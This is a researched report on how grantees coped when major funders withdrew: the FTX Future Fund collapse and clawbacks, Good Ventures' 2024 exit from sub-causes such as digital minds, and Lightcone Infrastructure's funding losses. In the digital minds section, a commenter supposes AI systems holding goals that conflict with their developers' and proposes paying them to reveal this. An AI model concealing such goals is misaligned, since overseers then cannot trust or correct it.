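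The hypothetical organization from the first section shows how this differs from an ordinary sudden stop. Its $2 million reserve covers a shortfall of $200,000 a month for 10 months after its large funder leaves. Suppose that funder was FTX, and $1.2 million of the reserve is unspent FTX money. The organization has also already spent another $1.2 million from FTX that year. If the director sets the unspent money aside, the remaining $800,000 lasts four months. If the estate demands all $2.4 million, that is $400,000 more than the organization has in the bank.

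### How clawback works

A clawback is a legal demand, usually by a bankruptcy estate, that a recipient return money already paid. The estate consists of what the bankrupt company still owns, and its managers must gather as much as they can for the people the company owes. American law lets them undo some payments the company made before it failed, on the theory that a few recipients shouldn't keep money while others go unpaid.

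The estate can use two main kinds of claim. A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which here means since about mid-August 2022. A fraudulent transfer claim can cover payments made in the two years before the filing. It is harder to prove and tends to be used for large or irregular payments, but the recipient may have to repay even if it did nothing wrong and knew of no wrongdoing. The Future Fund existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within the two-year period.

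Charities are in a weaker position than ordinary suppliers. A supplier can argue that it gave the company goods or work worth the price, but a charity's research, however good, returns no money to the bankrupt company. Many grantees had received their money from the FTX Foundation, a nonprofit that was not part of the bankruptcy filing. This gave them only partial protection, because the estate can sometimes pursue later recipients of a bankrupt company's money, although those recipients have more defenses.

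### How the estate dealt with nonprofits

FTX's new managers said that some recipients had offered to return money, and urged others to do the same. They threatened to sue those who didn't and to ask for interest, Coinlive reported. In May 2024, Molly, Open Philanthropy's in-house lawyer, wrote in *FTX Examiner Report* that the estate's main law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, worked with a smaller firm on low-value claims. So even 18 months after FTX collapsed, grantees with small awards could not be sure that the estate would not pursue them. The estate had little to gain from many of these cases, since the 119 smallest awards in the fund's June list totaled only about $2 million.

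The clearest public figure comes from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and other projects. *EV updates* reports that the charities paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. About $4.2 million came from the British charity. Effective Ventures said the money had come either from FTX originally or from donors who knew about and supported its use for the settlement. Other donors could therefore give to its projects without worrying that they were paying off FTX's creditors.

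One settlement shows that repayment in full was a real possibility, but not what the estate would accept from a small research group. Lightcone Infrastructure, covered in a later section, also had to deal with the estate. Someone whose organization had heard from Sullivan & Cromwell posted *Organizations that return FTX funds* anonymously because they didn't feel comfortable annoying the firm under their own name. They recommended considering a second opinion if a lawyer advised repayment.

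For most recipients, the threat of a lawsuit from the estate ended in November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy filing. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post from January 2025, explains that recipients should now be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. Receiving a demand letter, or negotiating over one, did not extend the deadline. A grantee that had left its FTX money unspent since 2022 could now consider spending it, though the project it was for would have needed the money long before.

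### Open Philanthropy's emergency process

Open Philanthropy was the obvious place for these grantees to turn. The Future Fund had described its work as "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's, and Nick Beckstead, who signed the resignation statement, had run Open Philanthropy's AI safety grantmaking until 2021. But *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that the assets available to Open Philanthropy lost almost half their value during 2022. In the days around the collapse, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its "longtermist" areas, meaning AI risk, biosecurity and building the community of people who work on such risks. It said it would honor existing commitments and prevent harmful disruptions to its core grantees.

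On November 16, Open Philanthropy invited applications from the Future Fund's grantees in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. Grantees could apply if they had never received some of their money, if they wanted to set aside money they had received, or if the collapse had affected their funding in some other way. They could apply even if they had plenty of runway. Staff would judge these applications by the same standard as any others, and they expected that standard to rise. They warned that "a sizeable fraction" might not meet it, though they would give some weight to stability and continuity.

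The application was short. One applicant noted that Open Philanthropy told people to attach their old Future Fund proposals and not write anything new. It asked how much of the FTX money they had spent, which other funders they had approached, when they needed an answer, and what hardship a refusal would cause. It aimed to reply by the applicant's deadline, or within six weeks if the request wasn't urgent, but warned that it might take longer because it hadn't yet settled on its new standard.

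Open Philanthropy declined to guarantee grantees against clawbacks. One commenter had suggested a guarantee as a cheap way to spare people a lot of worry, while another pointed out that it could make lawsuits more likely, because the estate would know that someone was able to pay. That objection is reasonable, but without a guarantee, Open Philanthropy had to either replace money that a grantee might never have to return or leave the grantee with the risk.

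Stern, who worked on the process, offered donors giving six figures or more a choice between contributing to Open Philanthropy's effort and receiving applications directly. He acknowledged that the first option would effectively replace money Open Philanthropy would have spent anyway. A group called Nonlinear ran a separate emergency effort for smaller donors. JanB reposted an email from the blogger Scott Alexander, who expected both efforts to help some charities that fell short of their usual standards. He thought they would do this to protect the movement's reputation as a place where money doesn't suddenly disappear. But he was relying only on public posts, and Open Philanthropy had promised less than that in its terms.

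No figures were found for the number of applicants or the total paid. Berger lists the program among the year's grantmaking but gives neither number. Open Philanthropy reports $753,162 for individual grantees' career transitions, but it lists grants to organizations elsewhere. The best other evidence of the program's size is the staff time it took. Ajeya Cotra, who was new to grantmaking, worked full-time on what she called "FTXFF bailout grants" until about late January 2023, then took charge of a more normal AI safety program. Open Philanthropy had so few AI grantmakers that this work probably delayed decisions on other grants.

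### A higher bar for everyone

The pause lasted until about the end of 2022. By then, staff had ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-related funders. They divided the list into tiers and decided how far down the list they could afford to fund. In January 2023, Open Philanthropy reported that about 40 percent of its own past spending in these areas would meet the new standard unconditionally. Another 30 percent would qualify under some conditions, such as requiring little staff time to investigate. Its best guess was that 55 percent overall would still get funding.

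Open Philanthropy stressed that this did not make the other 45 percent bad grants, and it expected its total spending in these areas to stay level or grow. But some of the money would now go to projects the Future Fund might otherwise have paid for. Several readers asked Open Philanthropy to publish the tiers, or at least to tell each grantee its own tier. One reader thought Open Philanthropy had not told grantees their tiers. If so, a group just below the line would have had trouble knowing how close it had come.

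The Long-Term Future Fund, the next most obvious funder, was also under pressure. According to Bergal (2023), it raised its bar for funding at the end of 2022, while applications rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. Applications had been growing since 2021, so the collapse accounts for only part of the increase.

### What the lack of notice added to the loss

The collapse left less money to compete for, so groups that FTX had never funded lost money too, including Open Philanthropy's own grantees. In a reply to a reader, Open Philanthropy said it expected to end more grants than usual but generally tried to give organizations time to plan. The Future Fund's grantees had no warning.

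The hypothetical organization shows roughly how much six months' warning would help. Suppose its large funder stops without notice, there is no clawback, and the director immediately cuts spending by $600,000 a year. The shortfall is then $150,000 a month, and the $2 million reserve lasts just over 13 months. If the director had heard six months earlier and made the same cut then, the organization would have saved $300,000 before the funding ended, and its reserve would have lasted about 15 months afterwards. Including the warning period, the director would have had about 21 months to find new donors instead of 13, at no extra cost to the funder.

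Advance notice also lets people avoid decisions they can't reverse. The Future Fund once approved a grant to a law graduate within 24 hours so he could work on biosecurity instead of taking a law firm's offer. But someone who turned down a job for a Future Fund grant in October 2022 could have lost both by mid-November. With a few months' warning, they might have kept the job offer or asked to be paid up front.

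The lack of notice also meant everyone needed help at the same time. Even a six-week wait would take more than a third of the four months the hypothetical organization had left after setting aside its FTX money, and an individual living on a grant might not have been able to wait at all. If the same grants had ended at different times over a year, funders would have had fewer requests at once and more time to decide what they could afford.

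Another funder can fairly cheaply give grantees some of the time they lost. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's November statement opposed rescuing weak projects for a year or more but supported three-month exit grants to help people move on. If the fund's $20 million in AI grants up to June was meant to last a year on average, three months' support for every recipient would have cost about $5 million. Some of that would have gone to projects that deserved to end, but it would have given their staff time to look for other work. Open Philanthropy's career transition grants did something similar for individuals.

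## Good Ventures in 2024: leaving several lines of work at once

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", or lines of work within a larger focus area. The donors made this decision themselves, and their advisers at Open Philanthropy had to work within it. Neither organization published a list of the sub-causes. Sixteen months later, Good Ventures became willing again to fund work on digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious or have interests that matter morally.

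### What Good Ventures announced

The sub-causes made up less than 5 percent of Good Ventures' yearly grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. The foundation was not closing any whole program. It generally planned to keep increasing its giving in the areas it already supported, but by default it would not take on new causes in the near term. It had already notified the immediately affected grantees. It apologized to them and wrote that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work".

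Good Ventures explained that rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin". Every new cause or sub-cause took time and energy from the funder's leaders, which it had not planned for. It wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, ones its leaders had time for and felt "more bought in" on. Much of the later argument was about whether the leaders' lack of time or their weaker belief in some of the work mattered more.

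The exits affected some grantees more than the percentages suggest. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds and conducts research on wild animal welfare, was getting $2 million a year, about half its budget, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the announcement on an online forum on June 14. He apologized to grantees for the "negative surprise" and for his organization's part in not anticipating it. He warned that relying so heavily on one funder "represents a structural risk". He argued that more donors would make the fields Good Ventures supports more stable, partly because Good Ventures would spend less time and energy on those fields if it were no longer so much larger than the other funders.

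Berger also expected Open Philanthropy to set a higher bar, even outside the sub-causes, for any grant that might need much of Good Ventures' attention. A promising proposal could now fail because it would take too much of the donors' time. He later added that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy in weighing the costs and benefits.

The announcement also led Open Philanthropy to speed up its plans to advise other donors. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* calls this "a major change in our direction" and links it to Good Ventures approaching the level of spending its founders wanted.

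### The reasons Moskovitz gave

Dustin Moskovitz answered questions at length in the comments on Berger's post. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". While Good Ventures was expanding, money had seemed almost unlimited, and he and his colleagues had assumed that everything else was too.

In choosing what to leave, they looked for work that combined "low conviction + highest pain potential". Moskovitz was willing to put up with trouble for work he believed in, such as his political work in the United States, which he was continuing even though it made him anxious about retribution. But he had thought about insect welfare for a long time without becoming convinced that insects deserved support over chickens, cows or pigs. The work didn't cost much, but the number of small areas like it kept growing, and he preferred that someone who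 felt strongly about insects take charge.

He also felt responsible for what grantees did with the money, whether or not anyone blamed him for it. For example, he wanted to avoid finding out that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He had first tried to handle such cases individually, but his impressions at the time of a grant hadn't predicted its results well enough, and he didn't "sufficiently trust" Open Philanthropy's judgment either. So he ruled out broad categories, knowing that he would lose some valuable work. A blunt rule like this saves the attention needed to study each case, but it also excludes grantees who would never have caused a problem.

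One commenter suggested that Good Ventures give a single large sum to an independent grantmaker and let it decide how to spend the money. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. As an example, he said that people in San Francisco widely blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, and his only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that supported Boudin in later years. Clarifying this publicly helped only a little.

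That is only one case, but it makes his worry plausible. An endowment could still increase the number of people deciding what to fund, even if it did nothing for his reputation. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea in some years if it became impossible to attract a real variety of funders.

Many readers concluded that he was mainly afraid of bad publicity. He at first agreed with a comment that seemed to say this, but withdrew his agreement because he had understood it to include other burdens. He asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing. His reputation clearly mattered to him, but so did the worry, the time involved, and his dislike of paying for things he opposed.

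### The list that nobody published

Readers asked almost immediately which areas Good Ventures was leaving. Moskovitz replied that he wasn't detailing specific decisions because people used extra information as "additional attack surface area". He meant people in the effective altruism movement, who he expected would dispute the boundaries of each exclusion, so he chose to be "less legible instead".

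Berger named only digital minds, which he described as a potential new area that Good Ventures wouldn't fund. The other areas became known later or through other people. The table is the best reconstruction from public sources, but it may be incomplete.

| Line of work | How outsiders learned about it | Position after October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger's post in June 2024 | Open to recommendations |
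| Wild animal welfare | Grantees | No reopening announced |
| Farmed invertebrates, such as shrimp and insects | Grantees | No reopening announced |
| Right-of-center AI policy | Berger's update in October 2025 | Case by case |
| Macrostrategy and futurism, the study of humanity's long-term prospects | Berger's update in October 2025 | Case by case |
| Gene editing | One commenter's list, unconfirmed | Unknown |

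Good Ventures said it wanted other donors to take over some of the work, but keeping the list private made that harder. A donor who didn't know that Good Ventures was leaving shrimp welfare had no reason to look for grantees there. Moskovitz wrote that Berger and his colleagues were already talking to some interested donors. These private conversations may be enough to reach foundations that give millions, but they don't help people who give a few thousand dollars.

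Some grantees may have preferred not to be named. The Navigation Fund, a young foundation that offered to support several of the animal charities, had not published a list of them by the time Wild Animal Initiative wrote about the offer. As the charity understood it, at least one recipient feared that being named would hurt its reputation. That is a good reason not to name grantees but a weaker reason not to name the areas, although in a very small field, naming the area could identify the grantee.

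### Criticism and defense of the decision

Several critics thought "limited capacity" was a euphemism for the donors not finding the work valuable. Moskovitz answered that he generally believed all of it was valuable, at least in expectation. The critics were still partly right, because a shortage of time can explain why Good Ventures left some areas but not why it chose these. By Moskovitz's account, the choice depended on how strongly he believed in the work and how much trouble he expected from it.

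Others worried about the effect on research. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and had his own dispute with the funders, argued that AI risk was too complicated for a funder to decide which conclusions people could reach. Some researchers had come to study digital minds because they thought it would help make AI safe. One commenter, for example, proposed paying AI systems to reveal that their goals conflicted with their developers'. Offering such a deal would require knowing what the systems wanted, if anything.

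A commenter who worked on animal welfare said that some of the most promising projects, such as stunning shrimp before slaughter, could get funding only because people had once been willing to explore strange ideas. If so, a funder that avoids strange ideas would save itself trouble now but miss some of its best grants years later. That would be a serious loss for a funder that practices hits-based giving. But Good Ventures wasn't leaving every unusual area, and Moskovitz said he wanted other people to fund what it dropped.

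New funders might not solve Moskovitz's problem. One commenter pointed out that they might care less than Good Ventures about how the movement looked, so the work could become more embarrassing. Moskovitz answered that he wanted other funders to share the risk to his reputation, but also to help make decisions, persuade people and defend the work. The objection is reasonable if the main problem is bad publicity for everyone, but weaker if it is the time and stress that each grant involves for a particular donor.

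Someone else compared the exits to mass layoffs. Employers in the United States must give more notice when they lay off many people at once, because those people then compete for the same jobs. When a dominant funder leaves a whole sub-cause, its grantees all approach the same few donors at once. By this reasoning, Good Ventures owed its grantees more notice than if it had dropped the same number of groups in unrelated fields, even though the areas it left made up under 5 percent of its giving.

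Defenders of the decision mostly argued that donors should back what they believe in. One wrote that it seemed right for work to have wholehearted supporters, and expected the best projects to find them, though some great ones might suffer in the meantime. This argument holds only if such supporters exist and have enough money. Another defender noted that few donors of this size would have spent hours answering critics in public, as Moskovitz had. His answers were more informative than the original announcement.

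### Work on digital minds without Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy had recommended grants on this subject before. One was $237,931 for Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, to study AI consciousness and whether AI systems could matter morally (Longterm Wiki, *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*). A companion grant of $210,552 went to the Université de Montréal (Longterm Wiki, *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*). So in 2024 Good Ventures was mainly declining to let Open Philanthropy expand a small line of work, and much of the loss was grants that people had hoped for.

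Other funders stepped in within a year. In May 2025, *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities* announced a consortium hosted by Longview Philanthropy, with the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. The consortium offered research fellowships, money for people changing careers, and grants for applied projects. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* describes this as the first large-scale call for funding proposals specifically on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status.

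These funders did not have enough money for everything they liked. After the round closed, Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* still listed about $2.5 million in vetted projects that were ready to start but lacked funding. This is probably the best available measure of the funding gap Good Ventures left, although it excludes people who never applied. It is also less than 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025, so a lack of money was hardly what kept Good Ventures from funding this work.

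According to Longview Philanthropy's *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience*, the Navigation Fund, one of the replacement funders, has since transferred its part of this work to the Astera Institute. A grantee that found a new funder in 2025 might therefore have needed to get to know another one soon afterwards.

Longview Philanthropy opened another round in 2026 for much the same work as the year before (*New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, 2026). Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers typical initial grants of $50,000 to $2 million and research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year, and names the small number of people in the field as the main bottleneck. The time without Good Ventures may have contributed to the shortage, since people are less likely to enter a field when they don't know who will pay them. But the field grew anyway, and by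 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both hired people to work on these questions.

### Rethink Priorities and the temporary replacement money

Rethink Priorities, a research group that works on animal welfare, global health and AI, lost support in more than one area. A few months after the announcement, a staff member wrote that Good Ventures' funding for farmed invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of Rethink's work over the previous 18 months, including recent publications on shrimp and farmed insects. The staff member also thought Rethink had lost significant funding for work on digital minds, but called this speculative.

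The Navigation Fund committed to sustaining Rethink's work on insect welfare through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still lacked secure funding. Rethink had also raised some money for digital minds, but nobody had made a long-term commitment. Rethink therefore had to look for new donors in two or three small fields at once, and other former grantees were probably doing the same in each.

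Rethink Priorities reported a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 and said it could productively use at least $9.3 million. It was still working on digital minds and had started an AI Cognition Initiative and a Neglected Animals Project Fund. So the exits did not end its work on digital minds or neglected animals, although the budget doesn't show what Rethink would have done with the old funding. Rethink was larger and did more kinds of work than many groups in these fields, which probably helped it withstand the exits.

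The Navigation Fund made a similar offer to the other recurring animal welfare grantees that Good Ventures would no longer support. It offered Wild Animal Initiative about $1 million on top of an Open Philanthropy grant that already ran until June 2026. The charity estimated that the new money would last three months at its current spending, or five if it cut its budget by 40 percent. It was still planning cuts because the commitment wasn't binding and it did not want to replace one dominant funder with another.

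Open Philanthropy itself gave grantees different amounts of time. Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* (2024) lists a $200,000 "exit grant" awarded the month after the announcement. The program's funding then lasted until August 2025, while Wild Animal Initiative's lasted until June 2026. Open Philanthropy may simply have let each group's existing funding determine much of the notice it got.

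The Navigation Fund planned to decide in late 2026 whether to support these groups through 2027. Its funding gave them time to find other donors, but if it doesn't renew that funding, many of them could lose it at the same time, as happened with Good Ventures' money.

### The reversal in October 2025

On October 1, 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was open to supporting digital minds work that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy and a couple of smaller areas, case by case. Berger didn't think this was a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors and expected to find money for the best opportunities even if Good Ventures declined them.

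Searches turned up no public record of a digital minds grant from Good Ventures since the reopening. The Digital Minds Newsletter reported at the end of 2025 only that Good Ventures "appears now open" to such work. Good Ventures could be among the donors to Longview's 2026 call for proposals, which doesn't name them, or it could be making grants it hasn't published.

The same is true of right-of-center AI policy. Open Philanthropy had funded conservative groups before 2024, including the American Conservative Union in 2021 for a criminal justice program, so it had no blanket rule against them. But in the month of Berger's update, the advisers still listed such groups among the opportunities that Good Ventures sometimes declined.

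Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (July 2026) announced that Watney would oversee its work on US AI policy. He came from the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan think tank he co-founded. His appointment could lead to grants across the political spectrum, but it isn't evidence that Good Ventures has made any.

Berger gave no reason for the change on digital minds. One explanation is that the subject had become less strange. Twenty-two of the 123 pages in Anthropic's model card for Claude 4, which describes how the company tested the system, were about whether the system might matter morally. A donor who worried in 2024 about having to defend research on this topic would have found it much easier to defend in late 2025. Other funders had also started supporting the research, as Moskovitz had hoped.

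The donors may have expected digital minds work to cause less trouble than before, or become more convinced of its value. Either explanation fits his account better than a simple gain in free time. Considering grants case by case takes more attention than ruling out a whole category, and Good Ventures' AI safety giving was growing quickly, which presumably also took attention.

The reversal makes it easier to believe that Good Ventures was not judging its grantees in 2024, because it became willing to fund the subject again without announcing that the research had improved or that new people were doing it. The original decision wasn't necessarily a mistake, since waiting could have been sensible if the burden on the donors was high in 2024 and lower in 2025. Good Ventures had also said that it was narrowing its focus "in the near term", which left room for a return.

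Grantees couldn't plan around that phrase, and 16 months is a long time for a small organization. The hypothetical group from the first section would have run out of money 10 months after a sudden stop in June 2024, about six months before the reopening. A one-year exit grant would have kept it going for 22 months, until April 2026, leaving it about six months after Berger's update to apply again. An exit grant can also help the funder, since the grantee may still exist if the funder changes its mind.

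## Lightcone Infrastructure: one organization's account of being cut off

Lightcone Infrastructure, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, lost its Good Ventures funding in two steps. In 2023 Open Philanthropy made an exit grant to end its support for part of Lightcone's work, and in 2024 Good Ventures ruled out funding the rest. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, has written about this at length, and Dustin Moskovitz replied publicly. Many of the details come only from Habryka, who has said he thinks the funders' grants as a whole are "quite bad for the world".

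### What Lightcone runs

Lightcone runs LessWrong, a discussion site about clear thinking and the dangers of AI, and the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research. It also owns Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley that other groups rent. The people who gather around LessWrong are called the rationality community, and many of them work on AI safety.

Lightcone also helped build the software the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to divide money among applicants. Habryka's late-2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, names that fund as one of Lightcone's three big funders. The others were Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund.

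Buying Lighthaven, its venue, made losing a funder more dangerous for Lightcone. It bought the property, a hotel, for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. The FTX Future Fund didn't pay for the venue directly but encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. The purchase went through on November 4, 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Lightcone then owed $1 million a year in mortgage interest and had lost one of its three main funders.

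### The partial exit in 2023

Open Philanthropy recommended support for Lightcone in September 2022, reportedly $4.5 million over two years, although its later grant notice doesn't state the amount. In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did.

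LessWrong cost more than $1 million a year to run, so the larger grant, at about $1.3 million a year, could have paid for most or all of it. Lighthaven's costs exceeded its revenue by $800,000 in 2024. The $370,000 exit grant would have covered less than six months of that shortfall, with nothing left for other projects.

Besides funding for LessWrong, Habryka had wanted money to develop the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software and Lightspeed Grants, a funding round meant to let more donors use the same method. He later wrote that after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told him "out of the blue" that it wasn't interested in any project except LessWrong. By his account, he had still been expecting to explain his plans, and nobody had asked what the other projects would cost. His best guess was that staff had never really considered them.

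Habryka also had the impression, mostly from informal conversations, that people at Open Philanthropy thought this work was a waste of time. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy "may have" discouraged it. He accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time lost in finding more donors, but he was responding to Habryka's account and didn't confirm it.

One reader suggested a simpler reason for the refusal, that Jaan Tallinn already wanted to give through these systems and was the natural person to pay for them. Habryka agreed that refusing for that reason wouldn't have been crazy, but said the discouragement had done more harm than the refusal. If his account is right, Open Philanthropy turned down a project to bring in new donors about a year before its chief executive publicly asked for more of them.

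### Leaving a whole community

Good Ventures decided in 2024 to stop funding several areas, which made Lightcone ineligible for new grants, including for LessWrong. According to Habryka's appeal, Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend that Good Ventures fund "rationality community building", even if the work mainly helped AI safety researchers outside that community. He found the boundaries confusing, but they clearly excluded Lightcone.

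In the comments on Alexander Berger's announcement, Habryka objected that Good Ventures had done more than choose fewer areas. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still funded, but Lightcone could not get a grant. He called this "a complete blacklist of a whole community" that applied regardless of the merit of the work. He asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy decide whether Lightcone reduced the risk from AI, or to judge that himself if he had time.

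Moskovitz answered that having the time was "precisely the problem". He couldn't know all his grantees, and he didn't think he could separate himself from responsibility for them, "reputationally or otherwise", so "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". He wrote, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if he expected it to do more good than harm on average.

Rationalists value decoupling, their term for judging an idea separately from the other opinions of the person who holds it. Moskovitz also objected that this had become "a kind of purity test" and that the community welcomed people with fringe views as long as they were right about one unpopular thing. Habryka replied that listening to someone on one subject was very different from bringing them into the community, which he considered extremely selective about whom it respected.

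Another commenter wondered whether Moskovitz was thinking of Manifest, a prediction-market festival held at Lighthaven, and thought it unfair to blame rationalists for it. Moskovitz said rationalists actively made room for such people, even in spaces that weren't their own.

By the end, Habryka and Moskovitz mostly agreed about what Good Ventures had done. Habryka thought the announcement should have made it clearer that this was a blacklist, but he thanked Moskovitz for explaining and said he wouldn't call the announcement lying. They still disagreed about whether a donor is responsible for everything his money makes possible.

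Habryka argued that donors don't have to defend every grant, since the public lets billionaires buy yachts without much explanation. The comparison is weak because critics had already blamed Moskovitz for things his grantees did with other money. Habryka argued more convincingly that a good discussion platform will almost always host people its builders despise, because its purpose is to let others make up their own minds.

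This makes Lightcone unusually hard for a donor like Moskovitz to support. A program officer can read a research group's papers before renewing its grant, but nobody can check in advance what thousands of people will write on a forum or whom a conference organizer will invite to a rented venue. Even careful vetting of Lightcone's staff wouldn't have removed the risk that bothered him. But the rule also ended support for a site that AI safety researchers use whether or not they belong to the community. If Good Ventures wanted to help those researchers, the rule worked against that goal.

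### What other people have confirmed

Open Philanthropy staff have commented on some, but not all, of Habryka's allegations. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of the Lightcone grants, gave the most useful statement in a reply to the 2024 appeal. He wrote that because Good Ventures had left "this broad space", Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, or how much to give. He wasn't sure what it would have decided.

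| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy ended support for part of Lightcone's work in 2023 | Open Philanthropy's grant notice |
| Good Ventures' decision stopped the next renewal from being considered on its merits | Rose and Habryka |
| Good Ventures excluded broad categories of work | Moskovitz and Habryka |
| Open Philanthropy took six months and never asked about costs | Habryka |
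| Open Philanthropy staff discouraged work on funding systems | Habryka |
| The exclusion also affected SPARC, a similar European program called ESPR, and groups in Czechia | Habryka |
| Some groups risked losing all their funding if they began work in an excluded area | Habryka, who says several staff confirmed the policy privately |

Habryka's claims about other programs are plausible. SPARC's two-year grant from 2022 would have been ending around the time of Good Ventures' decision, and his list of excluded areas largely matches what others have reported. That makes him a fairly reliable source on which areas Good Ventures left, but it doesn't prove that any particular group lost money because of the rule.

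Rose's comment also shows that not everyone at Open Philanthropy wanted to renew the grant. He thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for AI safety, and that readers who shared Lightcone's goals and approach could reasonably consider it among the best places to donate. But he guessed that the benefit of each extra dollar would fall faster at Lightcone than at many other grantees, since users write most of what appears on LessWrong. He had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects.

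Open Philanthropy's own surveys suggest that poor results weren't the reason for dropping LessWrong. Open Philanthropy asked people it thought were doing promising work on catastrophic risks what had helped them get involved or become more effective. In the 2020 results that Lightcone published, SPARC had the lowest estimated cost per unit of impact, at $9, followed by LessWrong at $46. CFAR's figure was $273. So if Habryka is right about SPARC, Good Ventures excluded the two most cost-effective entries on the list.

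These figures leave out a lot. Open Philanthropy chose some of the organizations partly because their budgets were easy to find, and Rose doubted that the surveys captured harm well. The 2023 survey somewhat supports the partial exit. About 40 respondents listed LessWrong among their most important influences, not counting the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known author, while about 15 listed Lightcone's other work. But Lighthaven was too new for the survey to show much about its influence.

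In the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka claimed that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. He said projects then had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided". Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

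A commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly called the reputation story too simple. Habryka thought Moskovitz had rejected some misreadings but confirmed the main points. If the change began in mid-2023, it might also have influenced the partial exit that year, but the grant notice does not explain that decision.

### The settlement with FTX

Meanwhile, Lightcone was dealing with the FTX bankruptcy estate, which sued to recover money Lightcone had received in 2022. Habryka wrote that Lightcone had spent or committed nearly all of it before the fraud came to light. After paying for the renovation in early 2023, Lightcone ran out of money and stayed in the red until about the third quarter.

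He asked both remaining funders for money to return to FTX's creditors, and Open Philanthropy declined. On the advice of several lawyers, he left some of the estate's messages unanswered, which he later thought was probably a mistake.

Lightcone eventually paid $1.7 million, about half of what it had received from FTX. It spent another 15 percent, or roughly $500,000, on legal fees. Lightcone got better terms than Effective Ventures, but Habryka spent most of his energy in 2023 on the case.

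Tallinn and the parent organization of the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied the $1.7 million, mostly as an advance on later gifts. Tallinn expected to pay only half of what the fund recommended for Lightcone until the amounts he withheld totaled $1.29 million. The remaining $410,000 or so was effectively a donation.

Lightcone helped with the fund's software, but about half of the fund's Recommenders usually couldn't vote on Lightcone because of personal connections, so this work didn't give it easy access to the fund's money. Habryka estimated that two-thirds of Lightcone's 2022 funding sources had disappeared and that repaying the advance would use up half of the remaining third.

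### Two public appeals

Lightcone's spending fell from about $8 million a year to $3 million. Habryka credits its survival through 2023 to individual donors, including Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who gave $1 million each. By late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank, enough for less than a month. The 2023 grant was meant to last into 2025, but if Open Philanthropy had already paid it, little of it was left. No exit grant for LessWrong has turned up.

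Habryka asked the public for $3 million to cover the next 12 months. The figure was unusually high because Lightcone had postponed a $1 million interest payment and would have to make two within the year. Lightcone offered donors T-shirts, plaques and the chance to name parts of Lighthaven. A donor who gave $150,000 at the start had a garden named after him.

The appeal worked. In 2025, Lightcone spent $3.1 million more than Lighthaven earned, and donations covered almost exactly that amount. Some of the money came from institutions, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, so small donors didn't replace the lost grants on their own.

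In December 2025, Lightcone asked for about $2 million to keep operating through 2026 and set a higher target of $3 million. If it raised less than $1.4 million and had no firm promises of more, Habryka expected to close the organization and sell Lighthaven.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to add 12.5 cents for each dollar Lightcone raised, up to $325,000. Lightcone had applied for 25 cents, but Tallinn's advance halved the rate. This gave donors much less reason to give than MIRI's dollar-for-dollar match did. Lightcone said that meeting its full target would bring it very close to paying off the advance.

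No final total for the appeal has turned up, but Lightcone evidently raised enough to continue. According to the description of *Oliver Habryka interview good discourse needs leadership*, Habryka has launched a "$35m/quarter project to reform grantmaking". This is probably Lightcone Commons, the new joint funding round. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen describes Habryka's plan for a better version of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's system.

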